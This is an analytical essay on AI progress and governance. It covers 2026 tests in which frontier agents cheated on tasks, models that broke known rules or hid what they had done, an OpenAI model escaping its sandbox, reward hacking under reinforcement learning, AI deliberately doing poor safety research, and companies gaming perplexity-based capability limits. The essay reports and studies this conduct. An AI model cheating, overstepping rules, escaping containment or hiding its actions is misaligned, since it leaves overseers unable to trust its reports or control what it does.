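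Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, also released in November, cheated in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. The older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent, according to Faisal, and the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such large differences suggest that a model's conduct depends heavily on what its developer does, and that more capable models do not have to behave worse.

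Even at a low rate, an organisation that gave GPT-6.2 Astra 10,000 tasks a day with similar opportunities to cheat could expect about 80 cases of cheating a day. Results from one set of tests may also not carry over to another. Earlier in 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, without prompting the models to cheat. It counted any action that broke an explicit rule or went outside the limits of the task. All five models cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time.

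Some of the models cheated despite knowing the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

None of these tests found an AI with a long-term plan of its own. The models were trying to complete tasks that people had given them, so the results provide little evidence about whether AI would ever go to war with people. They matter more for ordinary cooperation, because people cannot safely delegate work to an agent that hides what it has done. They also make a legal contract with an AI less attractive, since the other party would have to check whether the AI had done what it agreed to do.

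Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that small offences are a warning about how a model may behave in more important work. A model might behave better when more is at stake, but nobody should count on it. The Decoder reports that AISI also warns that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. Deleting a shared file might set another team back a day, while an AI that took the same kind of shortcut when running a national electricity grid could cut off a hospital's power.

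## How long would the intermediate stage last?

The fourth premise of the case for working with weak superintelligence is that the intermediate stage lasts long enough for the AI's help to take effect. Expectations range from about a year to several decades. People disagree mainly about how much AI can speed up its own improvement, and evidence on that question only began to appear in 2026.

### The argument for a short stage

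I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines were better than people at designing machines. His argument is a reason to expect a series of improvements, but it doesn't determine how long each one would take. If each one took ten years, people could spend decades working with AI that was only slightly ahead of them.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the question of speed into a formula:

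rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the effort doubles and recalcitrance stays the same, the system improves twice as fast. If the remaining improvements also become twice as hard to find, the rate doesn't change.

Bostrom expected the effort to surge once an AI did most of the work on its own design, because every gain in ability would then add to the effort. He also gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low near the human level. For example, an AI that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb the internet, and its owners could buy it many more chips. Developers have since used up much of this easy progress. They trained models on most of the public internet long before the models could match experts, and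 AI companies already spend enormous sums on chips. Whether the stage is short therefore depends mostly on how much AI contributes to AI research and how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

### When each improvement speeds up the next

Recent models combine these two factors in a number called *r*, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort on it doubles. Software doubles when it can do twice as much with the same chips, such as run twice as many copies of an equally capable AI. This *r* is unrelated to the *r* in Newman's model of compounding skill.

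Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* explains that a feedback loop accelerates progress only if each doubling of research takes less time than the one before, even though it requires twice as much work.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so research speeds up in proportion to improvements in the software. Suppose also that the first doubling of total research takes 12 months. If *r* is 2, the software is then four times as good. The next doubling needs twice as much work, but the AI works four times as fast, so it takes six months. If *r* is 0.5, the software is only 1.41 times as good after the first doubling, and the next one takes 17 months.

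| Doubling of total research | Months needed if *r* = 2 | Months needed if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 6 | 17 |
| 3rd | 3 | 24 |
| 4th | 1.5 | 34 |
| 5th | 0.75 | 48 |
| All five | 23 | 135 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. When *r* is 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

After the five doublings, software is 1,024 times as good if *r* is 2 and 5.7 times as good if *r* is 0.5. For comparison, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that GPT-4's training used about a million times as much effective computation as GPT-2's, counting better algorithms. A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings. Better software alone would supply about half of those doublings in under two years if *r* is 2, and an eighth of them in 11 years if *r* is 0.5.

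If the first series continued, it would reach infinitely good software after 24 months, so something outside the model has to stop it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that any such loop must level off, but think it could run for a long time first. By some measures, language models needed roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood.

Values of *r* close to 1 give less dramatic results. If *r* is 1.2, the doublings take 12 months, then 10.4, then 9.1, and the whole series takes almost eight years. If *r* is 0.8, they take 12, 13.8 and 15.8 months. Only the first case leads to an explosion, but an outside observer might need several years to tell the two apart.

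The stage could also be short without an explosion, because automating AI research might greatly speed up progress at the start. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that full automation would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. If software accounted for half of AI progress in those years, an eightfold speed-up would produce four years' worth of AI progress in one year, even if *r* were exactly 1.

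Nobody knows the value of *r*. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that doubling research effort has generally more than doubled software performance, and they put the chance of accelerating progress at about even. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but warns that this result relies on limited data and simplified models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that both the data and the models behind existing estimates are flawed. AI companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, so it is hard to know how much of the progress came from each.

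### The argument for a long stage

Newman expects the intermediate stage to be messy and to last for years, if not decades, and thinks it may not end in an explosion. In *Intermediate Superintelligence*, he predicts that AI will master the tasks of its own development a few at a time instead of all in one generation. New and complex tasks that need several levels of planning may come last. Until AI can do these, people will have to do them, and their speed will limit progress. If AI did 80 per cent of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only five times as fast, however intelligent the AI was. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* argues that such tasks need not prevent an explosion if AI takes them over quickly enough, though the evidence for this is indirect.

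Training and experiments also take time. If a new model takes three months to train, a company can produce at most four generations a year, no matter how good its designers are. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines this limit and the high cost of experiments, and concludes that AI could find ways around both. For example, developers can already improve a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

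The limit on experiments matters more if good thinking can't replace them. A laboratory might have enough chips for 100 experiments a month. If a better researcher can pick out the ten that matter, adding more and better AI researchers keeps speeding up the work. But if every idea needs its own experiment, the extra researchers have to wait for chips.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that an explosion from software alone looks possible if σ is 1 or more. If σ is below 1, the stock of chips limits useful research no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require new discoveries to make later ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could have caused it without AI. The data are too sparse to settle the matter. According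 to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that ideas get harder to find, that the slowest part of a process limits the whole, and that physical resources run out. He gives the example of computer chips, where doubling the number of components every two years took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

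This example is weaker than it looks, because research effort grew 18-fold, or slightly more than four doublings, while the number of components doubled about 20 times. That gives an *r* of about 5, well above the level needed for acceleration. Growing difficulty is therefore compatible with an explosion as long as output grows faster than effort. However, chip research also needed new factories, which AI could not have built by thinking faster.

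Thorstad's more serious objection is that intelligence may rise much more slowly than the resources that go into it. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only a steady rise in playing strength. Similarly, a thousandfold improvement in software might make an AI adviser only a little better at judging climate policies. But even a small gain from each doubling adds up quickly if the doublings come a few weeks apart.

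### How fast AI was improving in late 2026

Outsiders had little direct evidence on this until METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before since October 2025, though other reasonable ways of analysing them give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4,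 perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. AI still can't make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human direction, but researchers reported early signs that it soon might.

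Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is directly relevant to how long the intermediate stage would last, but the public can't check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details about bottlenecks, because it could help other companies speed up their research.

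In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates what the doubling implies about researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability depends on algorithms and training computation. Growth in computation has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Discovering better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and the chips available for experiments. With the same chips, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra also allows for faster research using up the easy ideas sooner, and estimates about ten times as much labour, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in a day. Anthropic's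 staff informally report a similar speed-up of about 12 times.

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, estimates by a different method that this increase makes a researcher more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

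Cotra's calculation is also some evidence for a longer stage, because a tenfold gain in labour has only doubled the pace. If algorithms and computation each supplied half of progress before the acceleration, doubling the overall pace required algorithms to improve three times as fast, which took nine times the labour. Doubling it again would require algorithms to improve seven times as fast as they originally did, with 49 times the original labour. AI may be able to supply that much labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that once AI matched the world's human researchers in total effort, its effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year if the trends of early 2025 continued.

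If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a slower projection by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both projections assume that a trend about a year old will continue. A burst of progress that later fades, as it would if *r* were 0.5, could look much the same in its first year. However, some informed forecasts have recently been too low. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

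### Anthropic's threshold

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the rule. The pace of improvement must double, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling.

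Anthropic said it based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. It did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned only that model.

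There is a good reason to act on expectations: benchmarks measure a model after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for clear results may notice an acceleration too late. Zinner writes that Anthropic has admitted this has already happened to it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they had not. If even people with access to internal data can't agree on whether the pace had doubled four months earlier, governments may find it hard to tell when the intermediate stage begins or ends.

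Neither announcement measures the length of that stage, because it has not begun. In November, no model did any task to the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. METR's estimate covers tasks with clear answers, which AI already does best. Part of the stage may already be over in mathematics, though, where AI has produced a proof too long for anyone to read, but AI has yet to reach the stage in judging which research is worth doing.

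We can still calculate how long the stage would last if we assume how much progress it requires. Suppose AI would take ten years, at the pace of 2024 and 2025, to go from modestly better than the best people to strong superintelligence. The ten years are only an illustration, since nobody has measured this. At twice that pace, the stage would last five years. If the pace kept doubling every year, so that it was twice the old pace in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, the stage would last two and a half years. If scarce chips and harder problems cut the pace to a third of its old level, it would last thirty years.

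### Treaties, elections and power stations

Most work on wicked problems moves only as fast as institutions do. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

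People and institutions, however, would not speed up with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest imagining the past century with technology advancing at its normal rate but everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A tenfold acceleration would fit 50 years of technological change into one five-year parliamentary term. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help significantly, but think good decisions would still depend on the speed of human thought and on institutional schedules.

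The treaty that protects the ozone layer shows how long a successful response can take. In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Rich countries largely stopped producing CFCs by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. Britain moved away from coal power faster. Coal supplied about 40 per cent of its electricity in 2012, and the last coal-fired power station closed in 2024.

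If an intermediate stage had started at the beginning of each effort, this is how far people would have got by the end of it:

| Length of stage | Ozone, from 1974 | British coal power, from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | No treaty | Coal still supplied about 30% of electricity |
| 10 years | No treaty, and no discovery of the ozone hole | Coal supplied less than 2% |
| 30 years | Rich countries had largely stopped making CFCs, but developing countries had not | Finished after 12 years |

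An AI adviser might have shortened some of these steps. If better science and better proposals had cut the 13 years between the warning and the treaty to three, and everything else had taken as long as it did, rich countries would have stopped production after 12 years instead of 22, and developing countries after 26 instead of 36. A ten-year intermediate stage would still have ended before rich countries stopped production.

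Solving climate change will probably take longer than phasing out CFCs or Britain's coal power. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and they soon had substitutes to sell. Britain already had gas-fired power stations that could replace some of its coal power, and it still burns gas. A full energy transition also requires replacing cars, boilers, steelworks and ships, many of which last for decades.

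Institutions can sometimes move much faster than usual. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery, because governments paid for factories in advance and companies ran several stages of the work at once. AI could also speed up construction. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots eventually to build factories and power plants with little human labour, which would shorten the slowest part of an energy transition. But they expect this to start fairly gradually, because people would have to help build the first advanced robots. Much of a two-year stage might pass before the robots made a difference. Projects built by robots would also still need planning permission and the consent of people who live nearby.

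The intermediate stage could help with climate change even if it ended before the last coal plant closed. A battery design would still work after stronger AI had replaced the AI that produced it, and a treaty stays in force if the governments that signed it still want it. Even a short stage could therefore be useful if people spent it on inventions and on the kind of measures that Levin and colleagues recommend, which gain supporters as they spread and become hard to reverse. But a short stage would leave little time to learn from mistakes. If the stage lasted two years, and a country began a five-year trial of an AI-designed carbon tax at its start, the vote on the tax would come three years after the stage had ended. By then, much stronger AI might be recommending something else, for reasons that voters could no longer follow.

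Preparation could make a short stage more useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some tasks are feasible only if people start before AI progress accelerates, such as reforming slow institutions and removing rules that needlessly hinder governments' use of advanced AI. If a finance ministry needs 18 months to approve new software, a two-year stage leaves it six months to use the AI's advice. If it gets the approval in advance, it has the full two years, enough to draft a carbon tax and perhaps pass it, but not to build many power stations.

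## Is there a level that is both useful and safe, and could AI be held there?

If the intermediate stage is too short for AI's help to take effect, companies and governments could try to lengthen it by holding AI at that level. AI would have to be capable enough to help with problems such as climate change but not capable enough to take control from people. Such a level may not exist, because the same abilities can serve both purposes. An AI that can predict how voters, companies and foreign governments will react to a carbon tax may also be able to work out how to manipulate them.

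### Would safe AI be too weak to matter?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that no level of AI capability is both useful and safe for the task he considers most urgent, stopping anyone from building an AI that kills everybody. His first premise is that many developers will eventually be able to build one. He expects five others to be able to within two years of the leader, because the necessary chips are widely available and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Even if all the large developers held back, he argues, smaller ones would catch up unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

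His second premise is that a weak AI does nothing to stop these other developers. He compares it to a sponge, which is very safe but won't prevent a rival company from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that someone would have to use a powerful AI to stop every dangerous project. He calls this a "pivotal act", and his example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on. He doesn't recommend doing so, but thinks the example shows roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

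The last premise is that an AI this powerful would not be weak enough to be safe for that reason alone. It would have to act in the open world against people who didn't want it to succeed, using plans its makers could not have devised. Its makers also couldn't restrict it to the intended task. Yudkowsky points out that any program able to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, and an AI that could hunt down every GPU would have other dangerous abilities. Its makers would have to keep it safe by design, as engineers keep a nuclear reactor from melting down, and a serious mistake would leave nobody alive to try again. He concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts".

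The premises support this conclusion only if a single act must be enough to stop dangerous AI. They also leave a wide range between what people can already do and what an AI would need to be able to do to destroy every GPU. A weak superintelligence would fall in that range and might, for example, design a reliable way for countries to check one another's data centres, which human engineers have not managed. That would not stop dangerous AI by itself, but it could make a treaty possible. The premise about chips is also open to dispute, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. For that reason, Aguirre thinks governments could enforce limits on the AI tools he proposes.

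Yudkowsky also doubts that working with weaker AI would prepare people for stronger AI. The chance to prepare this way was one reason Steve Newman was interested in the intermediate stage. Some problems appear only once an AI is capable enough to cause them. A model that can't deceive its makers gives them no practice at catching deception, and Yudkowsky expects many other problems to appear only after deception does. The 2026 tests are mildly encouraging, because models that cheated and didn't report it gave researchers a minor form of deception to study. But a method that catches an agent hiding that it deleted a file might not catch a more capable agent that knows how the method works.

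### A range between useful and dangerous

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wants to use AI to improve people's ability to develop AI safely, judge how dangerous it is, and hold back when necessary. AI could find flaws in important software before a hostile AI exploits them, watch for AIs operating without permission, or help rivals negotiate an agreement and check that everyone is keeping it. Many people and systems would each contribute a little to what Carlsmith calls a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", and he thinks it is misleading to look for a single act instead.

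He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve these things radically but has no way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If *L* is the lowest useful level and *U* is the level at which AI could take control, the sweet spot exists if *L* is below *U*. Yudkowsky claims that *L* is above *U* for a pivotal act. He could be right even if *L* is well below *U* for finding software flaws or drafting a treaty. People can also raise *U* by taking better precautions, such as securing computers that an AI might otherwise break into, and AI can help with that work.

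Carlsmith's main worry is that AI will also speed up the development of more capable AI. Suppose AI has a capability of 80 on some scale, and people can safely manage anything up to 100. If capability grows by 20 per cent a year and the safe limit by 10 per cent, capability will be 115 and the limit 121 after two years. After three years, capability will be 138 and the limit 133, so AI will have become unsafe even though the limit rose every year. People could prevent this by using AI to speed up safety research until the limit rose as fast as capability, or by slowing the growth in capability.

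Safety research may struggle to keep pace with AI capabilities. Companies can sell a more capable model and can usually measure whether it is more capable. A safer model earns less, and it is hard to tell whether a new safety method would work on an AI that nobody has built yet. Carlsmith acknowledges that AI might deliberately do poor safety research, or that people might be unable to judge the results. He thinks it is unclear whether people will benefit from a sweet spot at all, and especially whether they would benefit for long. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, are more pessimistic. As Carlsmith understands their view, AI won't be able to help safely until people have made radical progress on alignment, and people may first have to enhance their own abilities.

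A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI for AI safety* objects to measuring capability on a single scale. A single scale is acceptable in a simple model, but an AI's safety also depends on many things besides its capability. This is a practical problem because current models have uneven abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. Two months later, the models that Epoch AI tested still fell short of its standard for staff. Escaping from a sandbox is far from taking over the world, but it suggests that AI could become dangerous at hacking before it becomes useful at judging policies. For a climate adviser, *L* and *U* would then depend on different abilities, and holding back the dangerous abilities might matter more than holding back AI as a whole.

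The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that even planning a pivotal act is harmful. If a company intends to use its AI to shut down every competitor by force, other companies and governments have good reason to distrust it and speed up their own projects. Critch preferred a process involving many institutions, including governments with the legal authority to stop dangerous work. This removes the need for one AI powerful enough to overrule everybody. The main objection is Yudkowsky's deadline, since the process takes longer and requires cooperation among parties that have so far found it difficult.

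### Do wicked problems need a decisive act?

Climate change does not require a pivotal act in Yudkowsky's sense. No single invention or treaty would end it, and the measures that Levin and colleagues recommend are meant to start small and gain supporters. Cutting emissions by half would prevent a lot of harm even if the other half continued. A weak superintelligence that improved batteries, found errors in economic models and suggested better trades to negotiators would therefore be useful even if each contribution were modest.

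Yudkowsky could accept all this and still say it makes little difference. If another developer builds an AI that kills everyone a year later, the better batteries will have been wasted. People who hope AI will help with climate change would call it useful if it improved things, while Yudkowsky's standard requires it to prevent more dangerous AI from arriving. Weak superintelligence could meet the first standard without meeting the second, but only if something else kept stronger AI from arriving too soon.

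Holding AI at a chosen level has all four features of a "super wicked" problem. Time is short, and the companies asking for limits are also building the systems that need them. No authority can impose a limit on every country, and it is tempting to agree to limits that take effect later, as governments do with emissions targets. The task is harder than climate change in one respect, because partial success may not be enough. If nine countries out of ten stop burning coal, most of the benefit remains, but a single AI developer could build the system that a limit was meant to prevent, even if all the others respected it.

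### Competition and the temptation to go further

Vinge thought in 1993 that no limit would last. He argued that competition favours less restricted machines, and he expected progress to continue even if every government understood the danger and was in "deadly fear of it". In his view, each advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a government that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

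This argument works best against limits that only one party adopts. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year while both respect a limit. If one breaks it, that company earns $15 billion and the other earns $4 billion. If both break it, each earns $8 billion and both face a greater risk of disaster. Each company earns more by breaking the limit, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both respect it. A fine of $6 billion would change this. A company that broke the limit would then keep $9 billion instead of $10 billion if its rival complied, and $2 billion instead of $4 billion if its rival also broke it. The fine would work only if someone could detect the breach and collect the money.

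Governments have enforced this kind of agreement before, in the ozone treaty. But the companies that made CFCs had substitutes to sell, and a CFC is easier to recognise than an AI that is slightly too capable. Military competition makes enforcement harder still, since a government that thinks its survival is at stake may break the agreement even if it faces a fine.

### The proposals of November 2026

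The leaders of the AI companies have begun to ask for limits themselves. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* by Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president. They propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

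Altman and Brockman propose to control the capability gap, letting AI improve along with people's ability to direct it. They think even aligned AI may need a limit. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), they argue that a perfectly aligned AI may still be beyond people's control if it is vastly beyond their understanding. This agrees with Conitzer's point that people might not know what to ask of a much more intelligent AI. Under their proposal, rules that forbade a strong superintelligence could still allow a weak one.

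OpenAI's proposal leaves out most of what would make a limit binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal gives no figure for the first limit, names no one to check compliance, and sets no penalty for breaking the rules. The proposal suggests only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future, and that society should decide how far it may exceed human intelligence. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

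That may be too harsh a judgment of an opening offer. OpenAI had already accepted some disadvantage by pausing its training in September, and it argues that shared rules are needed so that cautious companies don't fall behind. If Vinge is right, we should expect this complaint from a company that tried to hold back alone. But a limit that can always rise when developers judge that its conditions are met would not hold AI at any particular level.

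On the same day, Dario Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Amodei feared AI was approaching the point where it could build better versions of itself without people. Anthropic delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. The company also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, though Amodei acknowledged that he had previously called for 60 days.

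The effect of such a wait depends on how quickly one model follows another. If a company needs 91 days for each generation, adding 14 days to every cycle would extend a five-year intermediate stage to almost six years, and adding 60 days would extend it to a little over eight. These are high estimates, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait, and only Anthropic has made the promise. A wait gives people time to test each model before it contributes to the next, but AI would still pass through the intermediate stage.

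Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, also called that day for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand*, an announcement by the UK Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The independent checks could supply part of what OpenAI's proposal lacks. But none of these measures would cap AI's capabilities, and the other countries have not yet agreed to anything.

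### How to measure a limit

Anyone who wants to enforce a ceiling needs a way to measure how close a model is to it. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage that was not in its training data, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Before seeing each token, the model assigns a probability to every possibility. If it gave the *N* tokens that actually appeared the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

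perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*)

Suppose the passage is "The talks broke down", and each word is one token.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/4 | −1.386 |
| talks | 1/8 | −2.079 |
| broke | 1/4 | −1.386 |
| down | 1/2 | −0.693 |

The logarithms add up to −5.545. Dividing by four and reversing the sign gives 1.386, the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. The perplexity is exp(1.386), or 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A model that gave "talks" a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 2.83. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability means developers agree not to train a model whose perplexity falls below a certain figure.

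In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that this figure tracks the main source of AI's abilities. He thinks the many techniques developers use mostly draw on intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a huge amount of data. Prediction is equivalent to compression. A computer can store a token that has a probability of 1/4 in two bits, so the model in the example could compress the whole sentence into eight bits. To predict text well, a model has to learn whatever helps to determine the next word, such as the steps of the argument in a mathematical proof.

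Perplexity has practical advantages too. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that it has improved alongside advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a cap on computation misses. Developers can measure it before training the model to carry out tasks. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

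Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to start the process, though this showed competitors where the company stood. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. From 2022 to early 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the new rate, developers would reach a limit set 0.1 below the current level in less than eight months, compared with four and a half years at the old rate.

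Some of the apparent acceleration may not be real. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a fault in the measurement, and that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data. The post calls a fault unlikely. METR separately estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which also suggests that at least some of the acceleration is real.

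### What a perplexity limit would miss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls perplexity an excellent research tool and wants to collaborate on shared measures, but he objects to basing a limit on it. Perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't measure what the model learns later through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for doing well at tasks such as solving scientific problems and writing code.

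OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica reports capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain due to reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. If developers had frozen perplexity at about GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI might still have made most of the progress it made by late 2025.

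According to Lorica, Kaplan also warns that companies could use the time under such a limit to find better ways to train models. They would also have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. A model that learns to earn a reward may learn to cheat for it, as the tests of AI agents have shown. The limit could therefore slow the growth in capability but make the remaining growth less safe.

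In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. He compared downloadable reasoning models that had the same perplexity. Their scores on Epoch's capability index rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best downloadable models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If this also applies to the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, and an intermediate stage of five years would last nearly ten. The extra time would be worthwhile for climate policy, but most of the transitions that such a policy requires take longer than that. Ivanov isn't sure that the result would carry over to these companies, especially if they moved all their effort to methods that the cap didn't restrict.

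Perplexity also makes it hard to compare different companies' models, because it depends on how each model divides text into tokens. Suppose another model treats "The talks" as one token and "broke down" as another, and gives the whole sentence the same probability as before, 1/256. Its perplexity is the square root of 256, or 16, although it predicted the sentence as well as the model that scored 4. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* warns against comparing models with different vocabularies. Researchers can avoid the problem by dividing the bits of information by the number of characters. Both models need eight bits for this 20-character sentence, or 0.4 bits per character. Researchers would still have to use the same test passages and keep them out of everyone's training data.

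Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a company that trains a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, and it passes a test meant to block capable models. This trick would be easy to notice, but a company could use subtler ones. Auditors would have to read the training algorithms and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. It may also be unclear what counts as gaming, since a company could have good technical reasons to train its models to do something other than predict the next token.

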